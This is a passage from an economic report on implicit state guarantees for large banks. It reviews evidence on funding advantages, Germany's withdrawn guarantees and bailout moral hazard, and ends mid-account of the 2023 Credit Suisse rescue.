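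The IMF considered the raw comparison misleading. America's largest banks had more debt relative to their capital and issued longer-term bonds, both of which tend to raise the interest rate a bank pays. When IMF economists compared them only with banks of similar leverage, the largest banks did have a funding advantage.

Other differences push the comparison the opposite way. A large bank can spread its lending over more industries and regions, and the cost of its computer systems over more customers. Its bonds also tend to be easier to sell. Investors would accept lower interest for these reasons even if they were certain that the government would never help. Some of the apparent economies of scale may come from cheap, protected funding, so their effect is hard to separate from the guarantee's.

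In *The End of Market Discipline?*, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2016) tried to separate the value of an implicit guarantee from the other advantages of size by comparing financial firms with other companies. They collected prices for unsecured American bonds from 1990 to 2012, covering more than 300 financial firms and about 1,000 others. They estimated how much less the largest tenth of financial firms paid to borrow, after allowing for risk, leverage, profitability, the length of the bond and similar factors. They also found that size lowered borrowing costs more in finance than elsewhere, although large manufacturers and retailers should share any advantages that come from size itself.

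The largest financial firms paid roughly 30 basis points less to borrow over the period. Acharya and colleagues multiplied each year's advantage by the firms' uninsured liabilities and got an average of $30 billion a year, and more than $100 billion during the financial crisis. These dollar figures are rough, especially the crisis peak, which depends a good deal on the sample and method. Acharya, Anginer and Warburton's 2013 draft put the average advantage at 24 basis points and the 2009 total at over $170 billion, while Anginer (2014) told the Senate that the 2009 figure was over $150 billion. The $30 billion average hardly changed between versions.

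The paper's other test is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the average level of interest rates. Creditors who expect to bear losses should charge a firm more when it becomes riskier. The test measures risk mainly by "distance to default", the number of standard deviations by which the value of a firm's assets exceeds its debts. An improvement of one standard deviation in this measure cut the spread by 105 basis points for middle-sized financial firms, but by only 21 for the largest tenth. Lenders to the largest firms apparently gave much less weight to how safe their borrowers were.

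Outside finance the corresponding figures were 56 and 49 basis points, so creditors watched the largest companies almost as closely as the medium-sized ones. This matters for AI developers, which are not banks, because it suggests that size alone did little during those two decades to persuade bondholders outside finance that the state would protect them. Investors may have expected help for a few industrial companies, such as General Motors, and the authors point out that this would make their estimate of the advantage in finance too low.

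### Ratings with and without the state

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay. Some, including Fitch, give a bank two ratings, one for its own financial strength and one that also counts the outside help it could expect. The gap between the two reflects how much the agency thinks that help is worth. Suppose Fitch would rate a bank BBB on its own and A with state support. If A-rated bonds have typically paid 40 basis points less than BBB bonds, the funding advantage is 40 basis points.

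This method separates the bank's own strength from the expected support, so real advantages of size should affect both ratings and cancel out when the two are compared. Its weakness is that it measures a rating agency's opinion rather than the lenders'. Agencies base their judgments partly on past rescues and can be slow to account for new laws.

There is some evidence that investors share the agencies' opinion, though. When Acharya and colleagues added both Fitch ratings to their analysis of bond spreads, the rating that included outside support helped explain the spreads, and the stand-alone rating added nothing. Larger firms had better ratings when support was included, but their stand-alone ratings were not significantly better.

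Converting ratings into a dollar value requires an assumption about how ratings relate to bond spreads, and that assumption can matter more than the ratings themselves. Using the relation over most of the twentieth century, the IMF estimated that expected support was worth about $15 billion a year to the largest American banks in 2011 and 2012. With a more recent estimate of the relation, the same ratings gave $70 billion. The IMF also multiplied the funding advantage by all of a bank's liabilities, including insured deposits, which Acharya and colleagues left out. Including them probably inflates the IMF's totals, but the IMF also omitted large off-balance-sheet commitments, which lowers them.

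### Modelling default without a rescue

A third method compares the price of a bank's credit default swaps with its share price. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if the bank defaults on its debt, so a lender who expects a rescue will pay less for it. The share price should not reflect a rescue if everyone expects shareholders to lose their money even in a rescue, as Continental's did.

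The economist treats the shares as a claim on whatever remains after the bank has paid its debts. The share price and how much it fluctuates imply a market value for the bank's assets and a likely range for that value. The economist uses these to calculate the chance that the assets will fall below the debts, and the swap price that would be fair if creditors got no help. The actual price is usually lower, and the gap is the estimated value of the guarantee.

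Because both prices concern the same bank, its size and efficiency should affect them equally. But the method works only for the few dozen banks whose swaps trade often, and only from about 2005. It also assumes that governments never rescue shareholders. In 2008, the United States and Britain partly rescued them by buying new shares in troubled banks without wiping out the old ones. If investors expect that again, or if cheap debt has already raised the share price, the bank looks safer than it is and the estimate is too low.

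For 2013, the IMF obtained the following averages for the largest banks, in basis points. The last column shows how much expected support is worth to a bank already in distress, with a rating just below investment grade.

| | Default model | Ratings | Ratings, bank in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| United Kingdom | 60 | 20 | 75 |
| Japan | 60 | 25 | 75 |
| Euro area | 90 | 60 | 60 |

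The two methods' estimates agree for the United States but differ by a factor of three for Britain. The IMF attributes the gap partly to slow-moving ratings and to turmoil in the swap market during the euro area's debt crisis. By either method, the American advantage was well below its 2009 peak. But support was still worth 75 basis points to an American bank in distress, apparently more than before the crisis. Banks had become safer, but investors had not clearly become more doubtful about a rescue.

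In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, found that the largest banks had no funding advantage at that time but might have one in periods of financial stress, according to *Putting "Too Big to Fail" to Rest*, a note on bank borrowing costs during the Covid pandemic. Both parts of the finding fit the IMF's formula, because expected support is worth almost nothing when *q* is close to zero but can become valuable again as soon as banks look weak. To find out whether investors still count on a rescue, officials need data from a bad year or a way to compare banks at the same risk of insolvency.

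### What Lehman's failure changed

The 2008 crisis provided several such tests within six months. In March the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, by guaranteeing nearly $30 billion of its assets. Bear Stearns's creditors were safe, but its shareholders lost almost everything. The IMF noted that financial companies' shares fell unusually far on the day of the purchase, but the price of insuring their debt did not rise.

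In September the government let Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, go bankrupt. Acharya and colleagues compared bond spreads in the five trading days before and after the Bear Stearns rescue and the Lehman bankruptcy. The spreads of large financial firms, relative to those of small ones, fell by over 100 basis points after the rescue and rose by over 100 after the bankruptcy, when they also began to depend more on how risky each firm was. The IMF's default model gives a similar result for the remaining big investment banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, whose estimated subsidy grew after the rescue and dropped to zero in the month after the bankruptcy.

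These effects are large, but they come from a few chaotic days. The government rescued the creditors of AIG, a huge insurer, immediately after refusing to save Lehman, so investors were reacting to more than one piece of news. Prices in a panic may also reflect forced sales more than investors' considered views of government policy.

The shock to expectations did not last. The government soon supported the banks on a much larger scale. When the House of Representatives passed the bank rescue programme, large firms' spreads again fell by over 100 basis points relative to small firms'. *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations* (2017), which tracks the link between share prices and credit spreads, finds that bailout expectations peaked in response to the interventions after Lehman's failure. They returned to their pre-crisis level once the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law of 2010,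 was under way. *Bailouts And Moral Hazard*, which covers 781 banks in 90 countries, also finds that Lehman's default curbed moral hazard only in the short run.

*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) reaches a stronger conclusion about the longer run. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu began with a puzzle that appears in their 2019 slides. Big banks held much more capital after the crisis, so lending to them should have been safer and their credit spreads lower, but the spreads were far higher than before. One explanation is that creditors had stopped assuming the banks would be rescued.

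To test this, Berndt and colleagues estimated the bailout probability implied by market prices for the largest American banks. They found that, at the same risk of insolvency, the banks' borrowing costs were about 170 percent higher after the crisis than before it. With a rise of that size, a bank that used to pay a spread of 50 basis points would pay 135. According to the Australian National University, where two of the three researchers work, the data run from 2001 to 2022, and the estimated chance that an insolvent global bank would *not* be rescued more than doubled.

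Creditors may still see some chance of a rescue even after a 170 percent rise in the spread. In the IMF's formula, if a rescue spares creditors completely, the spread is proportional to the chance that no rescue comes. That rise would follow if the chance of no rescue went, for example, from 25 percent to 68 percent, and creditors would still think they had about one chance in three of getting their money back from the state.

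### How far the expectation has faded

Acharya and colleagues found in 2016 that the passage of Dodd-Frank had not noticeably reduced expectations of support. Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2022) repeated the work with data up to 2020 and found that after 2012 creditors responded to risk at the largest financial firms about as much as at smaller ones. The change is understandable because regulators took years to implement the law, and the earlier tests stopped within about two years of its passage. Falasconi's *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads* uses bank share option prices to estimate default risk. It finds that this risk had returned to its pre-2008 level, but spreads remained elevated by 34 basis points. Like the work of Berndt and colleagues, this is consistent with creditors expecting less help.

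The earlier data did not include a bad year, but the pandemic provided one. In March and April 2020 the Treasury and the Federal Reserve announced emergency measures. If investors had seen these as a promise to large banks in particular, large banks' spreads should have fallen more than small banks' spreads, as they did in 2008. Acharya and colleagues found no significant difference. This evidence is useful, but the pandemic was not a full repeat of 2008, because large banks entered it with far more capital and their losses had not started the emergency.

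Higher spreads could also have a cause unrelated to rescues. Lando (2023) reports that between 1987 and 2020 bonds of American financial firms paid on average 43 basis points more than bonds of industrial firms with the same rating, and that the premium grew in crises. The suggested reason is that a bank lends to many companies at once, so its losses come mostly when the whole economy is doing badly, and investors want a higher return for taking that risk. If they became more sensitive to it after 2008, spreads would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind about bailouts. The premium also makes it harder to use industrial companies as a benchmark for banks.

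The main dissent comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Under the rules adopted after the crisis, creditors of a failing bank's parent company are supposed to take losses so that the bank can keep operating. The parent's bonds should therefore have become riskier than the bank's. American Banker's *Is 'too big to fail' over?* describes a New York Fed study of the four largest banks, which found that the gap between the two had not widened as it should have. Default insurance prices showed the same pattern.

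Investors may not have believed the new rules. But the gap is also an insensitive measure while banks are sound. If a bank has a 0.2 percent chance of trouble, raising the loss investors expect in that event from zero to 60 percent would add only 12 basis points to the parent's spread, and a comparison of four banks could easily miss that.

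## Germany's withdrawn bank guarantees: does protection cause risk-taking?

Lenders charge a bank less when they expect the state to rescue it, but that does not prove that protection makes the bank take more risks. To show that it does, economists need to know how the same bank would have behaved without protection, and they can rarely learn this by comparing protected banks with unprotected ones. Governments rescue banks that are already in trouble, so rescued banks look risky even if the prospect of rescue never influenced them. Large banks can expect more help than small ones, but they can also spread their lending more widely, so they can reasonably make individual loans that a small bank should refuse. Many guarantees were also introduced during a crisis, when loans were going bad at protected and unprotected banks alike.

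Germany provides a better test. In 2001 it agreed to withdraw public guarantees from hundreds of banks for reasons unrelated to how risky the banks were, and its financial system was fairly calm at the time.

### Why a guarantee might make a bank more careful

The test's result isn't obvious in advance. Creditors who count on a rescue stop penalising risk, which encourages a bank to take more.

The economist Michael Keeley drew attention to an opposing effect in 1990. As in Evans and Gilpatric's model of judgment-proof companies, owners who expect years of good profits have more reason to keep the bank from failing. Economists call the value of these future profits the bank's franchise value or charter value, and a guarantee raises it by making borrowing cheaper every year.

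A model in Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, shows how the two effects combine. Let *P* be the chance that a bank gets into distress, π the chance that it is then rescued and carries on, and *V* the value of its future profits. Leaving out discounting, the bank's expected loss from distress is

*P* × (1 − π) × *V*.

A guarantee makes a bank's owners less afraid of distress by raising the chance of rescue, π, but it also gives them more to lose by raising the value of the bank's future profits, *V*. Suppose those profits are worth €100 million without a guarantee and €150 million with one. If the chance of rescue is 50 percent, distress costs the owners €75 million on average, so they have less reason for caution than they would without the guarantee. If the chance is 20 percent, distress costs them €120 million on average, so they have more reason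 for caution. If the rescuer always takes the owners' shares, as the FDIC nearly did at Continental Illinois, they lose the full €150 million.

In all three cases the creditors' indifference still pushes towards risk, so economists have to measure which effect is larger.

### How the German guarantees ended

German local governments own several hundred savings banks, which take deposits and lend to local households and small firms. The federal states and the savings banks own the Landesbanken, regional banks that lend to larger companies, operate internationally and raise money by selling bonds. Until 2001 the public owners had to give these banks enough money to operate and were liable for all their debts.

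Private banks such as Deutsche Bank and Commerzbank thought the guarantees unfair and complained in 1999 to the European Commission, which polices state subsidies in the European Union, according to DW's *German Banks Lose State Backing* (2005). On 17 July 2001 the Commission and the German government agreed to end the guarantees in stages, on terms set out in the Commission's *EU Agree Plan Ending State Aid to Public Banks* (2002). Debts agreed by 18 July 2001 stayed guaranteed for as long as they ran. Debts agreed in the next four years stayed guaranteed only if they fell due by the end of 2015, and debts agreed after 18 July 2005 had no guarantee. The banks' owners no longer had to put money in, and the law had to allow the banks to become insolvent.

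So from July 2001 the banks knew that they would lose their protection, but for four more years they could still issue guaranteed debt.

### Savings banks drop their riskiest borrowers

Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, studied 452 German savings banks from 1996 to 2006. These banks are suitable for testing the effect of removing a guarantee because they are small, with average assets of €1.8 billion. Creditors of a giant bank might have kept expecting a rescue even after Germany withdrew a written guarantee.

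Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler's 2012 draft gives the detailed figures. The researchers had the accounts of 87,702 business customers and used them to calculate a standard score of each firm's financial health, which combines ratios such as profits to assets and net worth to debt. After the agreement the average borrower's score was 7.7 percent higher, meaning safer. The average loan was €102,000 smaller, a fall of 17.5 percent. Borrowers also paid 88 basis points more in interest above the rate on government bonds, although they were now safer. (An earlier version of *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking* put the rise in interest at only 46 basis points, with nearly the same figures for borrower quality and loan size, so the interest estimate is the least secure of the three.)

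The savings banks became stricter mainly with new customers, whose scores improved by 0.49 between the two periods, compared with 0.13 for existing customers. A recession in 2002 and 2003 weakened German firms overall, which should have lowered the average score.

These figures compare savings banks only with their own past. Other German banks might have become pickier too, so the researchers also compared the savings banks with 877 commercial, cooperative and other banks that the agreement did not affect. They had no customer accounts for these banks, so they measured each bank's own safety by the number of standard deviations its returns would have to fall to wipe out its capital. The typical savings bank rose from about 24 to 40, while the typical comparison bank fell from about 71 to 37 (converted from the logarithms in the draft). The savings banks were much riskier than the others under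 the guarantee and ended up about as safe.

This is good evidence, but the comparison is imperfect. More than half of the relative change, measured in logarithms, came from the other banks getting worse. The recession may have hurt them more, or they may have taken on the customers the savings banks turned away. The comparison group also included a bank with more than €500 billion in assets, while the largest savings bank had less than €30 billion. But when Gropp and colleagues matched each savings bank with the four most similar banks in the group, they still found that the savings banks had become safer relative to those banks.

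Savings banks that had lent to weaker firms before 2001 improved more than the rest, by 0.29 on the borrower score compared with 0.08. We would expect this if moral hazard explained their earlier lending. But groups that start with unusually low scores often move back towards the average anyway. The researchers found no difference in trend between the two groups before 2001, which makes that explanation less of a worry.

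Why the savings banks changed is less clear. Gropp and colleagues think creditors became more demanding. The savings banks increased their insured deposits from 60.0 to 62.8 percent of assets and relied less on debt whose price depends on the bank's risk. The average spread on their bonds rose from 45 basis points in the 12 weeks before the agreement to 51 in the 12 weeks after, while the spread on the other banks' bonds hardly moved. But these bonds were issued before the agreement, which left their guarantee in place until they matured. Their holders had little new reason to fear losses, so the six-point rise is weak evidence of market discipline.

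Managers may instead have reacted to the news that their bank could now fail. In December 2003 the savings banks' regional support funds also announced that they would charge riskier banks more, which could have had a similar effect. But borrower quality had already improved between 2001 and 2003.

The savings banks also kept some protection. Those support funds still existed to help members in trouble, and local politicians could inject public money. *The Political Economy of Decentralization* (Bian, Haselmann and colleagues, 2020) examines the politics of such rescues. The experiment therefore compares a legal guarantee with weaker, less certain help. If the savings banks had lost all hope of rescue, they might have changed more.

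### Landesbanken borrow while they can

The same agreement seems to have had the opposite effect on the Landesbanken. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) examined 1,578 loans to German companies between 1997 and 2008. Nearly all were syndicated, meaning several banks shared the lending. A Landesbank led or co-led about a quarter of the loans.

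Before July 2001, the Landesbanken's borrowers were about as risky as other banks' borrowers and paid similar rates. Afterwards, their average score on a similar measure of financial health fell by 0.52 relative to that of other banks' borrowers. The Landesbanken's interest rates also fell by 54 basis points relative to other banks' rates, even though riskier borrowers should pay more. The Landesbanken kept a slightly larger share of the loans they arranged, so they weren't simply passing the risk on.

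Fischer and colleagues explain this by a fall in franchise value, the value of a bank's expected future profits. The Landesbanken knew from July 2001 that they would lose cheap funding, which reduced those profits and left the banks with less to lose if their risks went bad. But creditors had no reason to watch them more closely, because new debt still carried a guarantee until 2005.

If this is right, the banks with the most to lose from the change should have reacted most strongly. The researchers measured the expected loss by how far each bank's credit rating fell once the guarantee was gone. The rating fell by four or more notches at four Landesbanken, including Bayern LB and Sachsen LB. Compared with the other Landesbanken, these four moved towards riskier borrowers after 2001 and lowered their relative interest rates by about 50 basis points.

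The Landesbanken also borrowed heavily while new debt was still guaranteed. Sachsen LB issued 15.8 times as much public debt in the four years of the transition as in the two years before it, and Bayern LB 14 times as much. Their annual issuance therefore rose about eightfold and sevenfold, respectively. Across the eight Landesbanken in the study, those facing larger downgrades tended to increase their borrowing more, with a correlation of 0.83.

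Some of the money apparently went into off-balance-sheet companies that bought mortgage securities and other assets with short-term debt. By the end of 2006 the Landesbanken had €97 billion at stake in such companies. Sachsen LB's share was €25 billion, or 37 percent of its total assets. One company it managed, Ormond Quay, had equity equal to only 0.3 percent of its assets. Bailouts of Landesbanken began in 2007.

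The agreement did not cause all of this. Landesbanken already sponsored 6 percent of the world market in this kind of short-term debt in 2000, and by 2006 the market had doubled and their share had reached 8.4 percent. Their relative loan rates also stayed low after the transition ended in July 2005, perhaps because they still had plenty of guaranteed money to lend, or because creditors still expected rescues. The Landesbanken were large and remained publicly owned, so the agreement mostly replaced an explicit guarantee with an implicit one.

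Savings banks and Landesbanken went through the same four-year transition, so the delay alone can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. The difference in their businesses probably does. A savings bank had loyal depositors and no competition from other savings banks in its area, and it kept both advantages after the guarantee ended. A Landesbank's main advantage was cheap borrowing in the bond market, so losing the guarantee threatened a much larger part of its future profits. It could also raise billions in guaranteed bonds at short notice, while a savings bank depended mostly on deposits. No study has tested this explanation directly, and with only eight Landesbanken, a few badly run banks could account for much of the difference.

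Fischer and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow long transitions when they end guarantees. The Landesbanken's behaviour supports this, but if a guarantee ends overnight, creditors may rush to withdraw their money.

### Banks that merely expect help

The German agreement concerned a written guarantee. *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) studies expected rescues instead, using German supervisors' records of banks in distress between 1995 and 2006. According to the paper's 2011 draft, the records cover 3,517 banks. In an average year, 8 percent were in distress. About three-quarters of these received new capital, and the rest had to merge with another bank.

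Dam and Koetter first estimated how likely each bank was to get capital if it ran into trouble, then tested whether banks with better prospects of rescue got into trouble more often. A bank's size or bad loans might affect both its risk and its chance of rescue, so a simple comparison would be misleading. They therefore used regional political factors that influenced rescues but should not affect risk directly. For example, rescues were less common around state elections and more common in states that had a record of rescuing banks.

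Raising the expected chance of a rescue from one standard deviation below the average to one above it increased a bank's yearly chance of distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent. In the 2011 draft, which had slightly different results, that was a rise from a 38 percent chance of rescue to 89 percent. The effect is substantial, but it requires a very large change in expectations.

The method fails if politics affects lending in some other way. Local politicians often sit on the boards of German banks, and Fischer and colleagues cite research finding that government-owned banks lent more in election years. The rescue money in Dam and Koetter's study came from the banking industry's own insurance funds, not from taxpayers. This may make little difference to how much risk a bank decides to take, but an industry fund can monitor its members and replace their managers more easily than a government can.

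The 2011 draft also tested which actions by supervisors weaken the effect. Measures aimed at managers, such as dismissal, weakened it and fines helped somewhat, but warnings and restrictions on a bank's business did not. This suggests that supervision limits risk-taking better when the managers who decide how much risk a bank takes expect to bear some of the consequences.

The American rescue of 2008 is closer to what people usually mean by a bailout. Under the Capital Purchase Program, the Treasury invested $205 billion in 707 financial firms. *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) compares banks that applied successfully with unsuccessful applicants. The 2012 draft covers 521 listed firms, of which 416 applied and 329 won approval.

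Approved banks lent to riskier customers than rejected banks did, though they did not lend noticeably more. Their acceptance rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with rejected banks. The data include refused applications, so an increase in risky applicants is unlikely to be the only explanation. Approved banks also shifted corporate lending towards weaker firms and moved money from Treasury bonds into riskier securities.

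The approved banks' capital ratios rose by 13.6 percent relative to those of rejected banks, so they looked safer to regulators. But the ratios reflect only rough differences in risk between types of asset, and the banks had mostly moved to riskier assets of the same type. Duchin and Sosyura estimate that, despite the extra capital, the approved banks' default risk rose by 21.4 percent relative to that of the rejected banks.

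The 51 banks that won approval but never took the money increased their risk about as much as the banks that did take it. Approval itself seems to have mattered, perhaps because bankers saw it as a sign that the government considered their bank worth saving. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were so few of these banks and they had their own reasons for not taking the money.

The main difficulty is that regulators did not choose banks at random. They tended to reject the weakest banks, which may then have had to cut risk to survive, and this could explain some of the gap between approved and rejected banks. Duchin and Sosyura compared banks in similar financial condition, and also used banks' local ties to members of the relevant congressional committees to predict approval. The results held up but, as Duchin and Sosyura acknowledge, they cover a short period in a crisis.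 The main sample also leaves out 17 of the largest institutions, including Citigroup and Bank of America, although adding them made little difference.

A study by Del Viva and colleagues covers a much longer period, looking at American banks from 1980 to 2014. *Risky business*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, reports that this study too finds that bailouts encourage risk-taking, and that bank shares can come to resemble lottery tickets.

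### When a competitor has protection

A guarantee may also change how unprotected banks behave. In the theoretical model in Hakenes and Schnabel's *Banks without Parachutes*, a protected bank expands and competes harder for deposits, which reduces its rivals' profit margins. Suppose an unprotected bank pays its depositors 3 percent and lends at 5. If a protected competitor starts offering 3.5 percent, the unprotected bank has to match it or lose deposits, and its margin drops from 2 percentage points to 1.5. Its future profits are then worth about a quarter less, so it has less to lose by taking risks. Unlike the protected bank, it gets no offsetting increase in franchise value, so in the model it always takes more risk.

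Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2010), in *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, looked for this effect using 2003 data on more than 5,000 banks in 30 countries. They turned Fitch's ratings of outside support into rescue probabilities, from 1 for a bank almost certain of help to 0 for one that couldn't rely on it. For each bank, they then multiplied each competitor's market share by its rescue probability and added up the results. For example, if a bank has two competitors, one with 30 percent of the market and a rescue probability of 1, and the other with 20 percent and a probability of 0.5, its value is 0.4.

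Banks that faced more competition from protected banks took markedly more risk, but the protected banks did so only if the state owned them. Both findings remain in the published abstract of *Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*. If they are right, a study that looks only at protected banks could miss most of the harm, and one that uses their competitors as a benchmark could underestimate it.

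But data from a single year can't rule out other differences between banking systems. The rescue probabilities are also guesses, as the researchers admit, although other ways of estimating them gave similar results. And Germany's experience after 2001 doesn't obviously fit. When the savings banks became less aggressive, their competitors should have faced less pressure and taken less risk, yet the comparison group's risk went up. The recession may have hidden the effect, or the effect may have been small. The argument doesn't depend on the competitors being banks, so it could also apply to AI developers if lenders expected the state to save some of them and not others.

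### How far the findings extend

Together, these studies make it likely that protection often causes banks to take more risk, and that the increase can be large enough to matter. They do not support a general rule that more protection means more risk, because Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel found no such effect on protected private banks, and the Landesbanken took more risk when they learned that their protection would end.

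Much of the best evidence also comes from banks with unusual owners. German savings banks have a legal duty to serve their communities, and the local governments that own them have no shares to sell at a profit. Private shareholders have more to gain from a successful gamble, so they might respond more strongly to a guarantee. But they may also have more valuable future profits to protect, which would make them more cautious. The American study covers shareholder-owned banks, but only during and just after a financial panic.

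All the studies measure financial risk. A bank can increase this risk within weeks by approving different loans or buying different bonds, and the riskier ones usually pay more from the start. A company that runs dangerous technology takes more risk mainly by spending less on precautions or releasing a product sooner. A guarantee could encourage that too, but nobody can estimate the size of the effect from a bank's loan book.

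## Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023: the reforms put to the test

After the 2008 crisis, governments tried to make giant banks less likely to fail and their failures less damaging. If a failure would do less damage, investors would have more reason to believe a government that said it would not bail a bank out. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together regulators, central banks and finance ministries from the largest economies, lists the main reforms as capital surcharges, debt that can absorb losses, closer supervision and legal procedures for handling a failing bank.

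In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank in California and Credit Suisse in Zurich collapsed nine days apart. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) calls that spring's failures the first real test of the new procedures on a larger scale.

### Extra capital for the largest banks

A capital surcharge is extra shareholder funding that a bank must have because its failure would harm others. The international method comes from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors. It compares each large bank with the others in five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial firms, complexity, business abroad, and services that customers could not easily get elsewhere, such as payment processing. Scores are in hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 4 percent of the total on every measure scores 400.

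A bank that scores 130 is classed as globally systemically important and faces a capital surcharge of 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, which count safe assets for less than risky ones. The surcharge rises by half a percentage point for every additional 100 points, with a bigger jump at the top. At a score of 400 it is 2 percent, so a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets needs an extra $10 billion of shareholders' equity.

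American regulators calculate two scores for each bank and apply whichever surcharge is higher. The first is the Basel score. The second drops Basel's measure of how hard a bank's services are to replace and instead measures its reliance on short-term market funding, the kind that lenders withdrew from Continental Illinois. For the other four measures, it multiplies each bank's dollar amounts by fixed coefficients instead of comparing banks with each other. If every bank doubled in size, the Basel scores would stay the same, but the American ones would rise by roughly 70 percent. They would not double because the funding measure is relative to the bank's own risk-weighted assets. In 2024 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had a surcharge of 4.5 percent under the American method and 2.5 percent under Basel's.

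The Federal Reserve based its scale for capital surcharges on expected harm. If one bank's failure would do five times as much damage as another's, the first bank should have enough capital to make its failure five times less likely. The surcharge also gives a bank a reason to become smaller or simpler. But it is not a fee for an expected rescue, because the bank pays nothing to the state.

### Making creditors pay

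If a failing bank's losses still exceed its shareholders' money, a bail-in makes its creditors absorb the rest by writing down their claims or converting them to shares. Since 2022, the international standard has required most global systemically important banks to have combined equity and bail-in debt of at least 18 percent of risk-weighted assets or 6.75 percent of total exposures, whichever is higher. Most of the debt has at least a year left until it matures, so its holders cannot demand their money back in a panic as depositors can.

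Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of assets, or $500 billion after risk weighting. It has $60 billion of shareholders' equity and has issued $10 billion of additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds. These bonds pay high interest because the bank can stop paying it, and they lose their value or turn into shares if the bank gets into serious trouble. The bank also has $40 billion of ordinary bail-in bonds and owes $890 billion to depositors and other creditors. Its equity, AT1 bonds and ordinary bail-in bonds total $110 billion, which exceeds the minimum of $90 billion. Losses would fall as follows, in billions of dollars.

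| Loss | Shareholders | AT1 holders | Bail-in bondholders | Other creditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 130 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 20 |

After a loss of $80 billion, the authorities would convert the remaining $30 billion of bail-in bonds into shares. The bank would then have $920 billion of assets and $890 billion of debts, and could open on Monday with $30 billion of equity and new owners. A loss of $130 billion would also hit other creditors. In the United States, depositors would take losses only after most other unsecured lenders, and the FDIC would cover insured deposits.

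American banks issue bail-in bonds through their parent companies, so regulators can put the parent into resolution and keep the bank open.

The arithmetic of a bail-in is easy, but somebody has to impose the losses, perhaps on pension funds and in the middle of a panic. A bail-in replaces lost capital but doesn't provide cash. Depositors who no longer trust the bank may keep withdrawing their money, and the bank then has to borrow from the central bank to pay them.

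### Living wills and limits on rescuers

The Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest American banks to write living wills, plans that explain how they could go through ordinary bankruptcy without public help. In 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC rejected the plans of five of the eight most important banks, including JPMorgan Chase. A bank that doesn't fix its plan can face higher capital requirements and eventually an order to sell parts of its business. The plans are useful for things like showing which subsidiary would run short of cash first, but banks write them in calm conditions and have no way to rehearse a panic.

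The government has never used the Orderly Liquidation Authority, which lets the Treasury secretary hand a failing financial company to the FDIC if its bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. Usually, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must first recommend this. The FDIC may borrow from the Treasury to keep essential services running, but it has to wind up the company, impose losses on shareholders and unsecured creditors, and dismiss the managers responsible. If the company's assets don't cover the loan, creditors who received more than they would have in a liquidation pay first, and then other large financial companies pay.

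Dodd-Frank also limited rescues by the Federal Reserve, which could previously lend to almost any company in an emergency, as it did to AIG. It may now make emergency loans only through programmes that are approved by the Treasury secretary and open to a broad group of borrowers, not designed to save one company. It may never lend to an insolvent company. The FDIC, which guaranteed bank debt across the industry in 2008, now needs approval from Congress to do so again.

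These limits are meant to solve the problem in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example by taking the choice away from officials. But Congress can loosen them, as it did in March 2020, when it temporarily let the FDIC guarantee bank debt again because of the pandemic.

### The verdict in 2021

The FSB (2021) found that the reforms had reduced moral hazard and the risk to the financial system without serious side effects, though gaps remained. Large banks had more capital, and authorities had more options for dealing with a failing one. The FSB concluded that the benefits to society exceeded the costs. When it announced the findings, it added that investors seemed to regard the reforms as credible.

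The evaluation had little direct evidence because few banks had gone through resolution, and even the pandemic had not forced a government to decide whether to let a giant bank fail. It relied instead on how far countries had adopted the reforms, what obstacles remained, and what market prices implied about investors' fear of losses.

Authorities handled the few real cases differently. In June 2017 European authorities wiped out the shareholders and junior bondholders of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, and sold it to a rival for one euro without using public money. A few weeks later the Italian government prepared to put €5.4 billion into the bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena.

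Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, argued that banks were still too big to fail and that the Financial Stability Board had taken too narrow a view of equity by asking only whether it prevents bankruptcy and discourages gambling. Hellwig added that a bank with plenty of equity doesn't need to sell as many assets after a loss, which protects other banks from falling asset prices. A bank that already has too much debt may also resist issuing shares even when society would benefit, because part of the gain would go to its existing creditors. If Hellwig is right, bail-in debt is a poor substitute for equity, even when both would nominally absorb the same loss.

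### Why Switzerland set its plan aside

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, was on the global list and subject to all the main reforms. In 2021 it lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an American investment firm, collapsed. Further scandals and losses followed, and its deposits fell by 138 billion francs in the last three months of 2022. Its capital still looked healthy, at 14.1 percent of risk-weighted assets.

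A few days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the chairman of Credit Suisse's largest shareholder, Saudi National Bank, ruled out putting in more money. Credit Suisse's shares plunged and withdrawals accelerated. It announced it would borrow up to 50 billion francs from the Swiss central bank, but this did not restore confidence.

FINMA, the Swiss bank supervisor, had prepared a resolution under which Credit Suisse's owners would have lost everything and about 57 billion francs of bail-in bonds would have become shares. On Sunday 19 March the government instead announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. According to The Asian Banker's *Some lessons for crisis management from recent bank failures*, the authorities described this as a commercial transaction, although it depended on emergency decrees. One of these let the banks merge without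 a shareholder vote.

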